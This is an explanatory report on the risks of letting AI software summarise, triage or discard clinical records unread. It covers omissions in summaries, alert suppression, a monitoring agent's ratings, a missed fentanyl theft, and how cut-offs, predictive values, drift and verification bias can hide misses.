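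English practices that use AI to code hospital letters, such as Chiddingfold Surgery, still have staff check the codes. But Digital Health News reports that OneAdvanced designed its letter summaries to speed up review. A GP who receives a summary may therefore never open the original letter.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary that omits a finding discards part of the letter. Suppose a hospital asks a GP to repeat a kidney test in two weeks, and the summary mentions only the diagnosis and the new tablets. A GP who reads only the summary won't order the test. Someone at the practice could still find the request in the letter later, but the patient will have missed the test, as they would have if a clerk had filed the letter unread.

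Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models omit information when writing clinical notes. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of the task. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the 1.47% rate of invented content. If each sentence of a 20-sentence letter had a 3.45% chance of being left out, the summary would have about a 50% chance of omitting at least one. Many of those sentences would not matter, and a summary has to leave some out.

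*OmitEHR* (2026) looked for important omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Its software listed ten possible omissions for each summary, and two doctors independently judged whether each was clinically meaningful. Both doctors confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, with an average of 2.84 per summary. They judged only the listed items, so the summaries may have had other gaps. The doctors also often disagreed. Of the 250 items, at least one doctor considered 141 meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful.

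In the Stanford pilot described earlier, physicians noted omissions in only 25% of AI-written hospital summaries. They gave feedback on summaries of their own patients' stays, while the doctors in *OmitEHR* reviewed different summaries and had a list of specific things to check. A low omission rate may therefore mean only that the reviewers didn't search thoroughly.

Omissions also seem to be common in software that hospitals already use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 comments on summaries produced inside their record system. Most of the feedback was positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts.

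Most single omissions probably do little harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. That average could still include a few dangerous errors. The study also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

Doctors leave things out too. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers scored AI and physician notes written for the team taking over a patient's care. The AI's notes averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' 4.16. The gap was wider for correctness, at 4.52 against 4.90. A practice may therefore lose little by replacing a colleague's summaries with AI summaries, but it loses more by replacing the full letter with a summary by either.

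A second language model is not yet a dependable way to check summaries for omissions. In *OmitEHR*, an ordinary language model and specialised software each listed ten possible omissions per summary. Both doctors confirmed only 17 of the ordinary model's 250 suggestions, compared with 71 from the specialised software. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models as checkers of clinical notes, and the best set-ups caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions. Human reviewers can also approve a faulty summary. In one study cited in that paper, clinicians who had the original document beside them found about half of what was missing.

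To find something missing from a summary, a checker has to read the original letter and decide what the summary should have included. This takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

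## What goes wrong when results, readings and alerts are filed without a look?

Much of the information that reaches a hospital comes from machines. Laboratory analysers send results, bedside monitors sound alarms, prescribing software warns about drugs, and devices in patients' homes send blood pressures and weights. Most of these records are numbers with a known range, so software can check them more easily than it can judge a letter. For some tests, laboratories already release about four-fifths of results without laboratory staff looking at them.

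### How laboratories release results unseen

Some laboratories release test results without human review, a practice called autoverification. After an analyser measures a blood sample, software applies a set of fixed checks to the result. The software releases the result to the doctor who ordered the test if it passes every check, and otherwise holds it for a specialist.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes the checks for one laboratory's thyroid tests. First, staff run quality-control tests on the analyser every day, and the software holds back patients' results if these become unstable. The software then looks for warnings from the instrument about the particular sample, such as a clot, bubbles or too little blood. Next, it compares the result with upper and lower limits, which the laboratory chose with hormone specialists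 after studying six years of its patients' results. Finally, it runs a delta check, which compares the result with the patient's previous one and holds the new result if the change is too large.

Some laboratories also check that results are consistent with each other. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it cannot exceed the total. Zhongshan Hospital in China designed a system in 2012 with 359 rules for 60 tests, according to *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*. Nearly two-thirds dealt with the analyser's measuring range and alarms. Only eight dealt with critical values, which are results so abnormal that a doctor needs to know at once.

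Different laboratories release a similar share of results this way. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, the software passed 78.9% of 83,699 blood-clotting samples in the second half of 2017. It passed more than 90% of results for each of the four tests, but about a fifth of samples had at least one result that failed. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compared four sets of rules for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The four sets passed between 78.8% and 83.7% of results.

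Small choices in the rules determine which results a person sees. HbA1c is reported as a percentage, and the laboratory tried two versions of the delta check. One held a result if it had changed by more than 8.5% of its previous value, and the other if it had changed by more than half a percentage point. A rise from 10% to 10.8% would pass the first version and fail the second. Results from 1,618 patients passed the first but failed the second.

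All these checks flag results that are impossible or unusual, so a wrong result that looks ordinary will pass. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's name on a tube, a delta check may flag the difference from that patient's earlier results, but only if there are any. High doses of biotin, a vitamin supplement, can distort some thyroid tests so that a healthy person seems to have an overactive thyroid. A laboratory scientist reviewing the same numbers would probably miss many of these errors too, so the errors are a weak argument for checking every result by hand.

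Autoverification is also safer than most of the systems described so far because the software replaces only the person who checks whether the number is right. The doctor still receives the result and decides what it means for the patient. That protection disappears if the doctor's practice has its own software that files normal results, because both systems could then work as designed without any trained person looking at the result.

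### Too many alarms

Alarms and drug alerts are meant to interrupt people, and there are far too many of them. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) cites an intensive care study in which only 15% of alarms were clinically relevant. A nurse who learns that most alarms are irrelevant may be slow to respond to the ones that matter.

Prescribing software has the same problem. It warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, but they can usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Doctors most often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

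Doctors are often right to override alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting these to be less relevant, so the share of relevant alerts across all drugs may well be higher.

But some overrides harm patients. Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at harm from drugs, and all five found more of it when doctors had overridden alerts inappropriately. Hospitals could therefore make patients safer by removing the right alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that left on only the drug-interaction alerts considered relevant to intensive care. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%.

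Experts take a long time to sort alerts by hand, and a model can do it faster by learning from past staff decisions. The hospital's system logs every alert and whether the user accepted or dismissed it. Developers train a classifier on this log, and the software then hides any new alert that the user would probably dismiss. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) trained a model on two years of such data, and it accurately predicted from patients' characteristics when users would dismiss particular alerts, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024).

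Hospitals have little experience using such models. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI for medication alerts, one of which used almost 3.5 million alerts from a single year. Only two studies put their AI-based alerts into practice, and none tested its model on external data. A more recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes software that learns each prescriber's habits, but reports that only single-site studies have shown this software to be feasible.

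### Ignored does not mean unimportant

The log records what staff did with an alert, not whether they were right. A model trained on it learns to predict which alerts staff will ignore, and the hospital then uses those predictions as if they showed which alerts don't matter.

One study in Poly and colleagues' review shows how far apart the two can be. Nanji and colleagues looked at alerts in outpatient practices between 2009 and 2011 and judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The last column below is calculated from their percentages:

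| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. A model based only on how often doctors dismissed each type would treat the two alike. Real models also use details about the patient, but their developers still score them on how well they predict dismissals. A model that predicted these doctors' dismissals perfectly would hide 78 of every 100 kidney alerts, including the 69 that the doctors were wrong to dismiss.

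Software that hides the alerts it predicts a doctor will dismiss will also hide some the doctor would have acted on, because no model predicts perfectly. Supporters can argue that hiding an alert does no harm if the doctor would have dismissed it anyway, which is reasonable for alerts that nobody ever follows. But doctors dismiss alerts partly because there are so many. If the hospital removed the useless ones first, doctors might start paying attention to the kidney alerts, provided the software hasn't hidden those too.

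Staff may also ignore an important alert because it is badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts. It appeared because of old diagnoses on the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than the reason for admission, and nurses could not act on it from the alert itself, so they had good reason to dismiss it. A model trained on their responses would learn to hide warnings about suicide that the hospital should fix instead.

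The way an alert appears on the screen also affects whether it stops a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital whose software had three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. Some of this difference must come from what the alerts were about, because the hospital gave its most serious problems the highest level. But some types of problem got through more often because the hospital had downgraded them to reminders. In a model trained on the responses to those reminders, the hospital's earlier decision would count as evidence that the problems were minor.

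Staff cannot respond to alerts they never see, so hiding alerts also keeps the hospital from finding the model's errors in new data, unless it deliberately shows staff a sample of the hidden alerts.

Developers can avoid much of this by training on whether past alerts were correct rather than on how doctors responded to them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for evidence in the record that the patient has already taken the drug safely. An allergy alert for such a patient is probably false. Few types of alert can be checked so easily, though, and for the others someone with clinical training would have to judge a large sample of past alerts.

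The same problem would arise in a laboratory that trained a classifier on its specialists' past decisions to release or hold back results. If tired specialists had released a certain kind of error for years, the classifier would learn to release it too.

### An agent that reads home measurements

Patients with heart or lung disease often measure their own blood pressure, oxygen level or weight and send the readings to a monitoring service. Simple software flags any reading outside a fixed limit, which produces more flags than staff can follow up. AnsibleHealth, an American company that monitors such patients, has built an agent called Sentinel to sort the readings. It runs on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and looks up the patient's diagnoses, drugs, earlier readings and recent hospital stays before rating a reading.

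Each reading gets one of four ratings. "Emergency" means someone should make contact within an hour, and "urgent" means within a day. "Monitor" means someone should review the reading within 14 days, and "not an issue" means no one needs to do anything. If a service let the agent act on its own, the agent would discard the readings rated "not an issue".

Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three clinicians rated the urgency of each reading, and the majority view counted as correct. In 33 cases all three disagreed, which left 467 readings. Sentinel gave the same rating as the majority for 324 of them (69.4%), a more urgent rating for 105 (22.5%) and a less urgent rating for 38 (8.1%).

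Looking up the record helped in some cases. An 87-year-old patient weighed 72 kilograms, and most of the clinicians saw no cause for concern. Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before and had gained more than five kilograms in about two days, which suggested that she was retaining fluid. Two doctors who later re-examined the case agreed that it was at least urgent.

Sentinel also raised fewer alarms than fixed limits, but it missed more urgent readings. Fixed limits marked 250 of the 467 readings as urgent, while Sentinel marked 144 as urgent or an emergency. Of the 104 readings that clinicians considered urgent or worse, fixed limits failed to flag two and Sentinel failed to flag 12. Kim and colleagues say Sentinel had the best balance of the systems they tested, which is true only if having 106 fewer readings to follow up justifies missing ten more urgent ones.

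When Sentinel disagreed with the clinicians, it usually rated the reading as more urgent than they did. Kim and colleagues asked two doctors to look again at the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussing them, the doctors rated 11 at least as urgent as Sentinel had and put the other six between Sentinel's rating and the majority's. Kim and colleagues count all 17 in Sentinel's favour, although the doctors thought it had rated six of them too high.

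The doctors could see the agent's full reasoning and the clinicians' original ratings, so a persuasive explanation could have swayed them. The clinicians had no such explanation when they made their ratings, and some typically spent only about ten seconds on a reading. The second look may have been better because it was slower and better informed, or because the doctors were inclined to accept the agent's answer, and the study can't show which.

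Kim and colleagues do not report re-reviewing any of the 38 readings that the agent had rated too low. Reviewing only the over-ratings could make the agent look better but never worse, because whenever the doctors changed their minds, an apparent mistake became a success. Including the worst under-ratings would have taken little effort. The published totals imply that only two readings were rated at least two levels too low, so the doctors would have had 19 cases to review instead of 17.

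Under-ratings are also the more dangerous errors if nobody reads the discarded records. Sentinel rated 230 readings "not an issue", but the clinicians had wanted some follow-up for 27 of them, an elusion rate of 11.7%. One or two of the 27 were urgent. For the rest, the clinicians had asked only for a review within 14 days, and many patients would have sent another reading by then.

The second look also raises doubts about the other 203 readings. The clinicians had voted "not an issue" for nine of the 17 re-examined readings, and neither doctor agreed with them on any of the nine. If the clinicians underrated those, they may also have underrated some of the readings where the agent agreed with them. The study counts such cases as correct, and in practice nobody would look at them. A fairer test would give the doctors a mixture of over-ratings, under-ratings and agreed ratings without telling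 them which was which.

AnsibleHealth paid for the study and its staff carried it out, and the six clinicians who rated the readings also co-wrote the paper. According to the abstract, the agent beat every clinician at spotting readings that needed action, but in the detailed results one nurse practitioner caught 95% of them and the agent 91%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with clinicians, not whether patients did better.

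### The missing fentanyl

Monitoring software can also fail by never raising an alert. At Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, a nurse anaesthetist stole fentanyl for about four months in 2025 while the hospital was using AI software meant to detect such thefts. KFF Health News found the case in a disciplinary order from the state's nursing board, and CBS News published its report, *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*.

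Fentanyl is a very strong painkiller, and staff are supposed to record and throw away any left over after an operation. Hospitals used to look for thefts by comparing drug-cabinet records with patients' notes by hand. Software now makes most of those comparisons and flags suspicious patterns for staff to investigate. Erlanger used Sentri7, made by the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer. When such software raises no flag, it in effect discards the records of that drug.

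According to the board's order, the nurse admitted that he began taking leftover fentanyl in March 2025. He used it once or twice a week at first and daily by June. In late June, colleagues saw him on duty at the surgery centre, slurring his words and swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and the hospital dismissed him.

Erlanger then audited his records for the four months and found about five occasions when drugs were missing and Sentri7 had not flagged them. It also found other mismatches between the drugs he had taken out and those he had recorded as thrown away, which the board said "should have been flagged by the automated monitoring system".

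He probably stole fentanyl dozens of times, so the audit may not have found every theft. If he recorded a leftover dose as thrown away and then kept it, the records would match, and software that only compares records could not detect the theft. The board's criticism is about the cases where the records did not match.

The nursing board wrote that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital but did not explain what that meant. Wolters Kluwer declined to answer questions about Erlanger and said it remained confident in its software. One of its executives, Kristy Drollinger, said in an interview not specifically about Erlanger that Sentri7 has no learning phase, because the company trains it on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data.

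Terri Vidals, founder of the company Rxpert Solutions, suspected that the hospital's staff had used the software incorrectly. She said detecting this kind of theft was one of the software's most basic functions and there might be more to the story. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, offered another explanation. In his experience, such software works well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating theatres, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

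Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the software was still learning, the hospital should have kept checking records by hand until the software had finished. If staff had set it up or used it wrongly, they needed better training, and Wolters Kluwer might need to make such mistakes harder to make. If the problem was using the software in the operating theatre, every hospital that does so should have people watching those drugs more closely. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because Erlanger declined to comment and the state's health department told KFF Health News it had no other documents about the failure.

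In a published 2022 study, the software identified all 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs at ten hospitals, between one week and 18 months sooner than people had. The study's lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Because the sample was so small, the software could miss up to 13% of such thieves. All 22 had been caught by other means, so the study could not show how well the software finds thieves whom other methods miss.

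American hospitals must report stolen drugs to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, but they don't have to mention software that failed to detect the theft. Three specialists in preventing drug theft told KFF Health News that they had never before seen such a failure publicly documented. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors through its existing reporting network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A hospital can only report a failure it notices, and Erlanger noticed the software's failure because the nurse could hardly stand up.

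## How is the cut-off chosen, and what can a low miss rate hide?

Compared with fixed limits, AnsibleHealth's agent gave staff 106 fewer readings to follow up but missed ten more of the urgent ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much work a follow-up takes and how much harm a missed reading causes. A hospital that lets software discard records makes the same trade when it sets the cut-off.

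### The break-even point

Suppose a record has a chance p of being relevant, a person's review of it costs c, and missing a relevant record does harm worth H. Discarding the record saves c but causes an average harm of p × H. The hospital should therefore discard the record if p × H is less than c, so the cut-off is p = c/H.

If a review costs £2 and missing a relevant record does £20,000 of harm, the cut-off is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the record is relevant. Skipping a record with a 1 in 20,000 chance does £1 of harm on average, which is less than the cost of reading it. Skipping one with a 1 in 1,000 chance does £20 of harm on average, so someone should read it.

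This assumes that reviewers catch every relevant record they read. If they catch only a share s, reading a record prevents s × p × H of harm, and the cut-off becomes c/(sH). If they catch 80%, for example, the cut-off rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000. The more relevant records reviewers miss, the less harm each reading prevents, which justifies discarding more records unread.

Doctors reason the same way about tests. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces the idea to Pauker and colleagues, who in 1980 described a "test threshold", the chance of disease below which further testing is not worthwhile. In the version in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, the threshold depends on the test's accuracy, much as the cut-off here depends on s.

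The cost of review, c, includes the reviewer's pay, any needless tests the reviewer orders, and the harm to other patients who are delayed when a radiologist with a backlog spends time on low-risk films. A hospital with long queues can therefore justify a higher cut-off than one with staff to spare.

### Who decides how bad a miss is

Hospitals have no agreed value for H. One way to estimate it is to look at what clinicians already do. Radiologists who recall more women for tests find more cancers, but each extra cancer takes more needless recalls than the last, and the point where they stop shows how many needless recalls they accept to find one more cancer. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier estimate that American radiologists value finding a cancer 162 times as much as avoiding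 a needless recall, and puts the figure for European screening at 111.

This method assumes that radiologists have struck the right balance. It also gives one figure for all women, although Fan and colleagues point out that radiologists may be more willing to recall women at higher risk. Bernstein and colleagues object that such weights are hard to define and may be hard to justify economically or ethically.

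Health economists measure harm in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses them to weigh missed cancers against false alarms and cost. Patients may weigh these differently. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* put finding possible cancers ahead of reducing false alarms.

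In practice, the supplier may choose the cut-off without anyone stating a value for H. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a British study in which the developer used 10,000 past cases from each screening centre to pick the cut-off that best suited that centre's usual recall rate. The developer said it would do the same before the system went into real use.

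The hospital pays for reviews, but the patient suffers the harm. A hospital that counted only compensation claims would set H too low, because many patients would never learn that software had discarded their record.

Even a fair average for H can lead to bad decisions when the harm of a miss varies between letters. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses malaria to explain why clinicians act on smaller chances when a disease is lethal and urgent. Suppose reading a letter costs a GP practice £2, and the practice sets H at £20,000 for every letter, which gives a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. If missing a letter about possible cancer does £200,000 of harm and missing one about a repeat prescription does £200, the right cut-offs are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. With the single cut-off, the software would discard a cancer letter that had a 1 in 20,000 chance of being relevant,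 though the average harm of discarding it is £10. It would keep a prescription letter with a 1 in 1,000 chance, where the average harm is only 20p.

### A framework for mammograms

Bernstein and colleagues used their Californian mammograms to show how a hospital could compare cut-offs without putting a value on harm. For each past mammogram, the hospital needs to know the software's score, whether the radiologist recalled the woman, and whether doctors diagnosed breast cancer within a year.

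For each possible cut-off, the hospital counts the mammograms that would go unread and the cancers among them, which gives the elusion rate. It then subtracts the cancers that radiologists had also missed, since reading those mammograms had not helped. Finally, it subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists might find with a shorter list to read.

The last column below is calculated from the study's counts:

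| Cut-off score | Mammograms left unread | Cancers among them | Of those, caught by radiologists | Cancers in the rest that radiologists had missed | Share of those they must now catch to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 60,493 (53%) | 109 | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

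The study reports no additional missed cancers at the 0.05 cut-off, but this result assumes an illustrative catch rate of 30%. At a rate of 10%, the hospital would miss about 17 more cancers overall. Bernstein and colleagues say the true rate probably varies with the cut-off, and that measuring it would require radiologists to read the same images with and without the software's sorting.

The break-even comparison also treats all cancers as equally harmful to miss. The 30 women with cancer whose scans go unread may have more dangerous tumours than the women whose cancers radiologists newly catch. The study did not break down its results by age or breast density.

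The 0.20 cut-off comes from Youden's J, a common formula that picks the score where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Bernstein and colleagues call it "mathematically optimal", but the formula implies a value for H that nobody chose, because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of specificity. In this group, a point of sensitivity is about nine cancers and a point of specificity is about 1,130 normal mammograms. Missing one cancer therefore counts the same as reading 131 normal mammograms, so at £2 per reading, a missed cancer is valued at £262.

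The American weight, which counts each lost cancer as 162 needless recalls, is much stricter. At the 0.05 cut-off, the software would spare 2,444 women a needless recall but lose 30 cancers, which count as 4,860 needless recalls. At 0.02, it would spare 593 women and lose two cancers, which count as 324. Only the lower cut-off has a benefit larger than its harm, though this calculation leaves out the reading time saved and any extra cancers that radiologists catch. Fan and colleagues applied the weight to a different American test and found no cut-off that made screening significantly better. They found no significant loss until the software removed more than 30% of mammograms, but the test included fewer than 200 cancers, so they could easily have missed a small loss.

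The last mammograms to be discarded are also riskier than the totals in the table suggest. Moving the cut-off from 0.04 to 0.05 discards another 7,561 mammograms, including 18 from women who had cancer. That is 0.24%, twice the rate for the whole discarded group. Radiologists had caught 12 of the 18, or one for every 630 mammograms. At £2 a reading, leaving these mammograms unread is worthwhile only if missing a cancer does less than £1,260 of harm. Counting £100 for each of the 512 needless recalls avoided raises the limit to about £5,500, which still seems far too low for a missed cancer. The answer could change if radiologists read the remaining mammograms better.

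### What a high negative predictive value proves

Suppose 100,000 records arrive at a hospital and 2% of them are relevant. The software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%:

| | Kept for a person | Discarded | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant | 1,980 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Irrelevant | 49,000 | 49,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 50,980 | 49,020 | 100,000 |

The software misses 20 records among 49,020 discards, an elusion rate of 0.04%. A supplier could advertise a negative predictive value of 99.96%.

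The 99.96% figure sounds impressive partly because so few records are relevant. If staff threw away 49,020 records at random, 98% of them would be irrelevant and about 980 would be relevant. The software is far better than chance, but the gap between 98% and 99.96% doesn't make that obvious.

The software still fails the break-even test. Leaving 49,020 records unread saves about £98,000 at £2 each, but 20 misses at £20,000 each do £400,000 of harm. For the savings to exceed the harm while the software discards about as many records, it could miss at most four of the 2,000 relevant ones, a sensitivity of 99.8%.

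A high negative predictive value can hide large differences in how many cancers a product misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial mammography product, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Each version rated about 80,000 of them low risk, with a negative predictive value of 99.9%. Choosing examinations at random would have given 99.2%. But the older version's low-risk group contained 32 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version's contained ten. A hospital that stopped reading low-risk mammograms would have missed about three times as many of those cancers with the older version.

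### Averages that hide a group

Suppose that a tenth of the relevant records in the example come from patients for whom the software's sensitivity is only 90%. They might be people who write in a second language, or whose clinic uses an unusual scanner. The software misses 20 of their 200 relevant records and 18 of the other 1,800. This group accounts for more than half of the 38 misses, but overall sensitivity falls only from 99% to 98.1%.

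A hospital might see no fall in overall sensitivity. If the software caught every relevant record from the other patients, sensitivity would still be 99%, and all 20 misses would come from the same group.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a Swiss screening programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, they ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past mammograms from three makes of machine. With the same cut-off for all three makes, the software flagged 83.8% of the cancers overall. It flagged 90.5% on Siemens machines and 90.5% on GE machines, but only 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips machines took a quarter of the mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 screen-detected cancers the software missed.

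The Philips result comes from only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could be from 48% to 81%. Poor images are an unlikely explanation for the low sensitivity, because radiologists had caught 33 of the 35. Anyone checking only the negative predictive value would hardly have noticed a problem, because it works out at about 99.8% for the Philips machines and 99.9% for the Siemens ones.

Blum and colleagues then chose a separate cut-off for each machine. This raised sensitivity on the Philips machines to 77.1%, still well below that on the others, so they suggest that a programme may have to stop using the software on some machines. They chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms, which tends to make results look better than they would on new ones. The supplier had licensed the software for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the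 scores differed between them.

Women in the discussion groups for *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* expected AI to work equally well for everyone screened. This is hard to check for small groups. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on 115,973 British women and found no consistent disadvantage for any group. But only 21 of the women with cancer were of mixed ethnicity, and the researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers in each group.

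### Scores that are not probabilities

The break-even rule requires the probability that a record is relevant, but many systems produce a score that looks like a probability and isn't one. In the Californian study, 1,430 mammograms scored between 0.19 and 0.20. If the scores were probabilities, about 280 of those women would have had cancer within a year, but eight did (0.56%). A hospital that calculated a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 and entered it as a score of 0.0001 would discard nothing, because no mammogram scored that low.

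A hospital can correct this by calibrating the scores. It groups past records by score, finds the share of each group that was relevant, and uses that share as the probability. But measuring very low probabilities takes a very large number of records. The lowest-scoring group in California had three cancers among 11,287 mammograms, about 1 in 3,800. With so few cancers, the true rate could be from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 18,000. Even with a study of 114,000 mammograms, a hospital cannot tell whether this group's cancer rate is above or below a cut-off of 1 in 10,000.

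A cut-off that works for one set of patients or machines also may not work for another. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms with deliberately mismatched cut-offs. When cut-offs set on Philips images were applied to GE images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. When cut-offs set on GE images were applied to Philips images, the systems found 11% to 33% more cancers, but false alarms rose by 63% to 442%.

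The Philips cut-off was too strict for GE images in all three systems. In the Swiss programme, which used different software, the Philips machines needed the lowest cut-off. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a correction that worked for another product. Settings also differed between hospitals in the prostate scan study by Fransen and colleagues. The same formula set the limit on disagreement between the model's versions at 0.094 for one Dutch hospital and 0.037 for the Norwegian one.

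### Drift

A cut-off that works at first may stop working because of drift, which happens when a change in patients, equipment or practice makes a system less accurate than it was in testing. Kelly and colleagues saw this when they ran Google's software in the background at 12 London screening sites from November 2023 to February 2024. They had set its cut-offs using mammograms from about 2016. After two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were flagging 3.8% and 5.3%.

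The researchers changed the cut-offs, aiming to keep the software's flag rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. At one service, the software then flagged 6.7% and the reader 4.7%, just within the target. At the other, it flagged 10%, more than five points above the reader's rate.

New equipment may explain part of the change. In the older mammograms, the software flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor. More changes of this kind are likely. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found that image-processing settings varied between machines and that software versions changed over time. It did not measure the effect on AI.

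In London the drift produced too many flags, which staff would notice quickly because they would have to deal with them. If scores drifted the other way, the software would flag fewer women and discard more records, and the hospital might mistake the lighter workload for success. Kelly and colleagues had to rely on the number of flags because they did not yet know who had cancer, but that number varied so much from week to week that a gradual change would be hard to spot.

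The elusion rate can also rise while the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the share of relevant records in the example rose from 2% to 4%, perhaps during an epidemic, the software would miss 40 records instead of 20, and the elusion rate would roughly double to 0.08%.

### The same error at every site

Two hospitals using the same software and cut-off will tend to miss the same kinds of record, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong result. When a radiologist misses a cancer, a colleague at another hospital may well see it. If fifty hospitals used the software in the example, they would miss 1,000 relevant records between them, and many of those misses could share one cause.

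Updating the software may not remove such errors. In the Norwegian study, the older version did not give its top score to 95 of the 737 cancers found at screening, and the newer version did not give it to 48. Both versions gave lower scores to 37 of the same cancers, compared with about six expected if their errors were unrelated. The update also created new errors, because 11 cancers lost their top score. Both radiologists had judged three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious.

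Faults outside the model can also affect many patients at once. In Aberdeen, an old coding error kept 4,992 women's mammograms from the software. De Vries and colleagues found that cancer was as common among those women as among the rest, so checking the software's accuracy on the mammograms it did receive would not have revealed that any were missing.

One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix them everywhere, faster than hospitals could retrain every radiologist. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and each hospital sees only a small part of it. If one type of record accounted for a twentieth of the misses, each of the fifty hospitals would have one such miss among its 49,020 discards. That miss would look like bad luck unless the hospitals compared their cases.

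## How can a wrong discard be found and undone?

Each of those fifty hospitals would find its one miss only if someone read the right record among 49,020 discards. If nobody reads the discards, the hospital's own figures can also make the software look better than it is.

### Why the figures improve when nobody looks

Verification bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when the result affects who gets checked for the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan looks normal in the other 400, and only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

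Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if five of every 40 people with normal scans have cancer, there should be about 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans. The same scaling gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

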